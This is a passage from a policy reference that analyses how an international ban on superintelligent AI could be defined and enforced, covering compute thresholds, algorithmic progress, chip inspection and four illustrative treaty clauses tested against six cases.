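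Most of the uncertainty is in *k*, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of models. Two families improved about fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third improved twentyfold. The researchers distrusted the third result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the best training methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

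A single yearly rate may be a poor measure of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Compared with an older design called the LSTM, newer methods cut the compute needed about eightfold for very small models, but about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. Spread over ten years, the larger gain averages about 2.3 times a year, but a single invention, the transformer, accounted for 72 per cent of it when measured on a logarithmic scale.

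MIRI's plan would adjust the limits based on tests of models from permitted runs. If a new method helps large models more than small ones, those tests will understate what a secret run above the cap could achieve.

Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and so need less training of their own. That was reasonable for measuring progress in methods, but someone evading a cap would have reason to use distillation, and Ansari lists it among the ways around existing thresholds. An evader could therefore reduce the computing power needed by more than the published rates suggest.

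### Capability added after the main training run

Developers can also make a finished model more capable without training a larger one. MIRI's draft counts any process that changes the model's parameters as training, including reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. The limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to each run on an existing model. Neither Article II nor Article IV states whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit. Ten runs just under the limit would total almost 10²⁴ FLOP. In the revised draft, inspectors could refuse to approve later runs, but a cumulative limit would be safer.

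A model's performance can improve without any change to its parameters. Better instructions or better software around the model can achieve this, and the draft's definition of training does not cover them. Developers can also let a model work longer on each problem, as reasoning models do. In the data of Ho and colleagues, every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

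Unlike a nuclear bomb, an AI model can become more powerful if its user runs it for longer. A limit on training compute does not account for this gain because it covers only the computing power used to train the model. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan may rely too heavily on a period in which capability depended mainly on large training runs.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors some control over how chips are used once a model exists. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. The draft does not limit how long anyone may run a model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems were not obviously able to advance ASI substantially just by running. If a later model could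 do useful AI research, the treaty would also need to limit what people run, which they expect to be harder to verify.

### The objection that AI is too general

Even if inspectors could measure compute perfectly, critics think AI has too many uses for nuclear-style controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and that weapons are nuclear technology's most important use in international politics. AI is useful in almost every industry, so restricting compute, its main input, would do far more economic damage than restricting fissile material.

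Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civil and military work. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium itself. They find no comparable line between peaceful and harmful AI.

One reply is that most users of AI never train a large model. Hospitals and law firms run models that others trained, and MIRI's draft would let them keep doing so. Few models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so the draft's cap at that level would directly restrict only a small number of companies, much as limits on enrichment affect few users of electricity.

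That reply is right about access, but it overlooks that users, though they do not train models themselves, would lose the improvements each new generation brings. Critics who think an uncontrollable system is unlikely have good reason to find that loss too great.

Supporters also reply that governments can lower the thresholds as methods improve. This would keep the cap effective but weaken the first reply. If methods improved sixfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, which is less than half the amount that MIRI's draft now lets anyone use without a report. The ban would then restrict universities and small companies that it did not originally affect. Exemptions for medical and other specialised models would protect some of them, but inspectors would have to check that each exempt model was as narrow as its developer claimed.

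AI Frontiers also argues that AI gains strategic value by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. The article accepts that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. The objection is therefore stronger against an "IAEA for AI" that tried to control all advanced systems than against a treaty aimed only at ASI. It still counts against any numerical cap, because a training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP will be very similar to one just below it.

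### Whether inspectors could keep track of the chips

The last reply is that chips are physical objects, whatever people use them for. AI Frontiers doubts that governments can control them as they control plutonium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expects Chinese companies to make equivalent chips eventually. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

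Large clusters are a better target than single chips because they are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their own limit of 16 is well below that, and enforcing it depends on sales records, police work and informers.

The cost of inspection seems manageable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimated that inspecting the most advanced chips would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's inspections, and might cost less than they do. The estimate predates today's largest AI data centres, so it may now be too low.

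Inspectors who find a chip still need to learn what it is being used for. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the data centre's owner cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work. A meter built into each chip would be more reliable. The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them.

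Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time that estimate allows. Until secure meters were widespread, a treaty would need inspectors inside the data centres. Ansari recommends the standard the IAEA applies to its seals, which is that tampering should leave evidence, so the meters would not have to be impossible to break.

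### A significant quantity of compute

By analogy with the IAEA's term, a "significant quantity" of compute would be the amount of training compute for which the possibility of creating an ASI cannot be excluded. MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is in effect a proposal for that amount.

Inspectors would need to convert a significant quantity of 10²⁴ operations into a number of chips, since chips are what can go missing. MIRI's draft requires states to update their register of chips at least every 90 days. In that time, one H100 running at full speed performs about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, so 130 of them would reach 10²⁴. If inspectors had no other source of information between updates, a significant quantity would therefore be 130 missing chips, or about 260 if the chips ran at half speed. After three years, it would fall to five chips with threefold annual improvement, or one chip with sixfold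 annual improvement.

The nuclear figures also depend partly on judgement, as the dispute over 8 kilograms of plutonium showed. But physics limits how far that judgement can go wrong, because scientists can measure how much plutonium of a given shape and density is needed to sustain a chain reaction.

AI offers no such measurement. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues can rank models, but its zero is the difficulty of one benchmark they chose as a reference, and no point on it marks the ability to defeat a government. Nobody knows the least compute that could produce an ASI either. Scher and colleagues point out that current systems need far more data to learn than people do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. The best available evidence is that models trained with a certain amount of compute have so far seemed harmless. This evidence supports a compute limit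 for the methods used to train those models, but it weakens whenever someone finds a better method.

A threshold's purpose also determines which way it should move. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold for extra duties from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That makes sense for a rule meant to pick out the leading models, because leading developers use more compute every year. But if a ban is meant to prevent a fixed level of danger, its threshold has to move down. In his draft, Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time and provides for a review at least once a year.

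A yearly review is not enough if the members can deadlock. Under MIRI's revised draft, either the United States or China could veto a lasting reduction in the cap, which would then become less restrictive as methods improved. The treaty could instead reduce the cap by a factor of three each year unless the members agreed on a different figure. Three is near the low end of current central estimates of how much methods improve each year, so the cap might still loosen, but much more slowly. If tests showed that the research ban was working, the members could vote to leave the cap unchanged.

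## A combined definition tested on six cases

The chemical and nuclear agreements each combine several kinds of definition, and a ban on superintelligence could do the same. A drafter could begin with a broad ban and make it enforceable by adding a presumption, revisable lists and numerical limits.

### Four illustrative clauses

The clauses below are this reference's own construction. Nobody has proposed them, and a real treaty would need much more detail.

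1. No one may develop, possess or operate a prohibited AI system for any purpose. This means an AI system, or a group of systems that someone has arranged to work together, that could by its own actions overpower the government and armed forces of a state named in the annex. Inspectors must assume the access and number of copies that an owner could realistically provide, and any modification that would be quick and cheap.
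2. The treaty's agency must presume that training breaches clause 1 if it exceeds the upper limit in clause 4, or if its data, methods or scale do not fit the use that the developer declared. The developer may rebut this with evidence that the training could not produce a prohibited system, but not with evidence of a peaceful aim. The presumption justifies an order to stop work. A criminal conviction under clause 1 requires proof.
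3. Owners and developers must declare the chip clusters, test results and existing models listed in the annex, and admit inspectors. The annex also lists approved training techniques. Members may revise these lists by the chemical treaty's simplified procedure. Nothing becomes lawful because a list omits it.
4. Developers must declare any training above 10²² operations and use only approved techniques for it. The upper limit is 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training of a model that existed before the ban. Successive training of one model counts as a single total, whoever does it, and so does the training of models meant to work together. Exceeding the upper limit without first rebutting the presumption is an offence. Both limits fall to a third each year unless members vote otherwise.

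Clause 1 follows the NPT's ban on nuclear explosives, which applies whatever their purpose. Clause 2 adapts the types-and-quantities test of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but requires the developer to produce evidence about the system, because an innocent aim does not make an uncontrollable system safe. Clause 3 copies the convention's chemical schedules. Clause 4 draws on the IAEA's significant quantities and the limits in the 2015 Iran deal, and takes its starting figures from MIRI's draft. Its lower limit triggers declaration and inspection, and its upper limit triggers the presumption.

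### The results

The table applies each clause alone and then all four together. "In time" means officials would have grounds to intervene before anyone finished a dangerous system. "Late" means the rule forbids the finished system but gives no earlier warning. Alone, clause 2 only compares training with its declared use, clause 3 only requires declaration and inspection, and clause 4 only restricts training by its size.

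| Case | Clause 1: ban | Clause 2: presumption | Clause 3: lists | Clause 4: limits | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large coding agent | Late | Misses | In time, for inspection only | In time | In time |
| 2. Large protein model | Rightly allows | Probably allows | Inspects, perhaps needlessly | Wrongly stops | Delays, then allows |
| 3. New method needing little compute | Late | Misses | Misses | Misses | In time above 10²² operations, late below |
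| 4. Small systems working together | Late | Misses | In time at large sites, if inspectors recognise the group | In time if the developer admits the connection | Partly in time |
| 5. Government defence laboratory | Late | Misses | In time if inspectors get in | In time if inspectors get in | In time if inspectors get in |
| 6. Older model that others improve | Late, and may wrongly cover the original | Misses | In time at large sites | Misses small changes with no shared record | Partly in time |

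### A coding agent and a protein model

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train an agent that writes and repairs software, and intends only to sell it. Clause 1 forbids the agent if it could overpower a government, but nobody can establish whether it could before it exists. The declared use does not help settle this, because more training probably makes the agent better at programming too.

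The run is 50 times the upper limit, which alone would require the company to show beforehand that the agent could not become a prohibited system. The company would probably fail, and if the agent would have been harmless, the treaty would have stopped a useful product. Whether that is a mistake or a reasonable precaution depends on how likely one thinks the dangerous outcome is.

The company might point to its own safety policy. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to stop or pause if their technology advances faster than their safeguards. Such a promise leaves the company to decide when that has happened. Clause 7 of ControlAI's British bill would prevent a developer charged with intentionally developing ASI from relying on a voluntary code or arguing that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

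Clause 1 should not cover an equally large model trained only on protein sequences and structures, because that model might predict how proteins fold very well but be unable to plan. A limit on computation alone would still block it. Such a limit could affect real projects, since EvolutionaryScale reported using slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024.

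With all four clauses, the developer could rebut the presumption by letting inspectors confirm that the training data contained only proteins. Inspectors might still ask why the model needed almost 50 times as much training as ESM3, and the developer might have to answer that nobody knows yet how much is useful. The exemptions in the revised draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body presume approval for runs between the two limits and supervise larger ones.

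Approval should not be permanent, because someone could later connect the protein model to a general agent, and the combination might be much more dangerous than either part. A protein model could also help a person design a toxin. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making that toxin as a weapon, so clause 1 does not need to cover this misuse.

### A dangerous system below the limits

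A new training method might produce a prohibited system with far less computation than expected, and this becomes more likely every year as compute needs fall. If the method takes 10²³ operations, it falls below the upper limit, so clause 4 alone would not stop it. A list of approved techniques would not stop it either without a rule about which training runs inspectors must check. The clearest benefit of combining the two clauses is that together they require the developer to declare the run and reveal the unapproved method.

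The combined definition fails below 10²² operations. Clause 1 still forbids the system, but the developer does not have to declare anything and may not know what the method will produce.

The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to reduce this danger by monitoring researchers. The agency could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they are and who employs them, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A note on the If Anyone Builds It website cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. But a student unknown to any agency could invent a method that needs far less computing power.

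Someone who makes a discovery by accident also needs a safe way to report it. MIRI's draft would require each state to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such discoveries. The four clauses would need a similar provision, since researchers who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

### Small systems that work together

Suppose an organisation trains 200 specialised models with 9 × 10²¹ operations each. One finds flaws in software, another writes persuasive messages, another moves money, and together they can do what none could do alone. Each training run is too small to require reporting, but the total is 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the upper limit. Clause 4 adds the runs together, so the organisation would need approval. But officials would not know to add them unless the organisation admitted that the models belonged together or an informer told them.

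Monitoring chips is another way to detect the group. The If Anyone Builds It draft treats chips as one cluster if their owner has networked them to "perform workloads together", and it bars owners from rotating small stocks between sites to defeat monitoring. Running the 200 models at large scale would therefore require a declared site. But inspectors there would mainly be looking for forbidden training, and might ignore a collection of finished models doing apparently ordinary work.

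ControlAI's bill defines ASI as "an AI system", in the singular. Under Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, singular words normally include the plural, so a court could apply the definition to several systems that met it only through their combined abilities. A defendant could argue that each system must meet the definition separately. Clause 1 avoids that argument by explicitly mentioning groups of systems.

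The definition covers only groups of systems that someone has arranged, because otherwise it might include all the trading programs in a stock market. But if systems with different owners began to cooperate without anyone intending it, no owner would have broken clause 1. That is fair to the owners, but the danger would be the same as from an arranged group, so the agency should be able to order a shutdown without accusing anyone of an offence.

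### A government laboratory

A defence ministry builds a system to find and block attacks on its networks, and trains it to carry out attacks so that it can recognise them. The training fits the declared use, so clause 2 alone does not rule the system out. But clause 1 has no exemption for defence or governments.

Clause 1 would cover the system if it could overpower any state named in the annex, even if it always obeyed its own government. Such obedience is no defence under the existing drafts either.

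Inspectors' access is the uncertain part. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a state must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the state must approve the inspection team, and it can face no more than 20 such inspections a year in its territory. A government could delay an inspection by objecting to inspectors, although lists of inspectors approved in advance would make this harder.

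If secrecy prevents proper checks at a declared site, the draft requires the owner to switch off the AI hardware. Inspectors or other approved methods must verify that it stays off, which can be done without reading any military software. A government that refuses is visibly in breach, even if nobody can prove what it was building. This doesn't help with a laboratory that other states have not found, so the result depends more on intelligence services than on the definition.

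### A model released before the ban

Suppose a company publishes a model legally, the ban takes effect, and 20 unconnected groups each improve the model with another 10²² operations. The extra training totals 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the limit for an older model. No group has done enough by itself to have to file a report, and the last may not know what the others did. Clause 4 adds all this training together, but this works only if someone records which earlier models each model was built from. The websites that distribute models could do this for public copies, but not for private ones. Someone could also improve the model by building better software around it, which would add nothing to the total.

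Clause 1 has the opposite fault here. Like the early summary by Sanders and Casar, it covers a system that someone could quickly and cheaply modify to reach a prohibited level. If a cheap modification became known, everyone who had downloaded the original would then possess a prohibited system. The treaty would need to provide for listing the model, announcing the listing, and giving people time to delete their copies before punishing anyone.

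National law also has territorial limits. The British bill would not punish someone who improved a model entirely abroad. A person in Britain who then knowingly ran it as an ASI would commit a new offence each day. But destroying that person's copies after a conviction would not affect copies elsewhere.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, report that open equivalents of OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. They suggest that governments may need export controls on trained models as well as on chips. Such controls could slow the spread of later models but could not recall one that is already public. The four clauses therefore work much better if they take effect before anyone releases a model close to the prohibited level.

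### Whether the clauses would chill lawful research

Researchers who can't tell whether a project is legal may abandon it, even if a court would have cleared them. Heavy penalties and presumptions that the accused has to disprove make this more likely. The burden is worse for a university group than for a company with its own lawyers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", though they think it necessary here.

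The British bill partly limits the problem. Before making safety rules for developers, ministers must give Parliament their evidence that the rules restrict no more than the identified dangers require. The burden they place on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk. But these protections don't apply to the offence of developing ASI.

The bill also requires a scheme to protect people who report accidents. Ministers would have six months after the bill became law to create the scheme, but the offences would take effect after three months. A researcher who made a dangerous discovery in between might have no protection for reporting it. Parliament could fix this by delaying the offences until the scheme exists.

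The lower limit is the main protection in the four clauses. Someone who trains a model with less than 10²² operations, on too few chips to require a declaration, usually has nothing to report, and an accuser would have to prove any breach. This protection shrinks as the limits fall. After three years the lower limit would be 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 chip at full speed performs in a little over four days. Many ordinary research projects would then need a declaration. That makes the criticism serious, and the agency would need a quick way to approve whole classes of harmless work.

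### Whether the lists and limits would become the whole ban

Officials may enforce the parts they can measure and forget the general prohibition. This is a realistic worry because the chemical treaty bans more than its inspectors check. Lamberth and Scharre describe an older case in which narrow wording mattered even more. Before the First World War, states banned the release of poison gas from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the rule technically allowed. The rule named one method of delivery and had no broader wording, so the case is good evidence for including clause 1. It is weaker evidence that states would ignore such a clause if they had one.

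A law can also use a number to define what it covers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an American bill, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Changing that definition would require a rule from the energy secretary and the approval of Congress. A system trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the definition, however capable it was.

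The last sentence of clause 3 legally prevents this, but the agency would also have to use clause 1. Each year it could publish an account of the work that had worried it despite falling below the limits, and it could order some of that work to stop. The suspension notice in the British bill would be a suitable tool. A minister may halt an activity if he or she reasonably believes that someone is likely to break the law and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to ASI. No training threshold applies. However, the bill sets no maximum length for a notice, so a drafter who copied it should add a time limit and a right of appeal.

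Narrowing clause 1 would reassure researchers, but it would also make the ban depend more on its lists and limits. Drafters can reduce this conflict by reserving prison for people who knowingly exceed a published limit, lie to inspectors or deliberately build a prohibited system. If some conflict remains, neglecting the general ban seems more dangerous than worrying researchers, because a new method, a group of small models or an improved older model could stay below the published limits.

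The complexity of the clauses may also be a weakness. Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The detailed arms agreements between Washington and Moscow are an exception, but they bound only two parties and limited what each could build in peacetime. A treaty on ASI would also govern development in peacetime, and the United States and China could begin with an agreement between themselves. But the treaty would eventually need nearly every other state to join, and many have no experts who could apply these clauses.

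### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control. They expect China to join a treaty and cheat, an objection that would apply however well the treaty defined AI. On definition, they argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a "category error". The same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section making this argument, which doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

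The argument is strong against rules about how people use a model, because an inspector can't tell from examining the model how its owner will use it later. It is weaker against the four clauses, because clause 1 would ban a system for what it could do, and clause 4 would count computation during training, when inspectors at a declared site have something to observe.

Dodge and Hochberg deny that computing time can be inspected or capped, yet they recommend strict American export controls on chips, cloud access and software. Officials enforcing those controls would need to define which chips are restricted and find out where they went, as treaty inspectors would. Dodge and Hochberg cite evidence of evasion, including a case in which Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. That evidence is a problem for export controls as well as for a treaty. Export controls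 have the advantage that the United States can impose them without China's consent.

Lamberth and Scharre give the best reply to the claim that arms control can't cover a general-purpose technology. Before the First World War, states made rules about poison gas, aircraft and submarines rather than trying to ban chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Many of these rules failed because of how armies and navies used the weapons in war, not because states couldn't define the weapons. A ban on all AI would be as impractical as a ban on industrialisation, but a treaty can prohibit something narrower.

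The comparison is imperfect because a prohibited AI system might be the next version of an ordinary assistant, whereas a submarine is easy to tell apart from a civilian engine. Lamberth and Scharre were also writing about military applications of AI, not superintelligence. Their case for controlling computing power applies more directly. They argue that even somewhat leaky controls can work, because a developer needs many chips in one project and a few smuggled ones are not enough. This will hold only as long as dangerous systems need that many chips.
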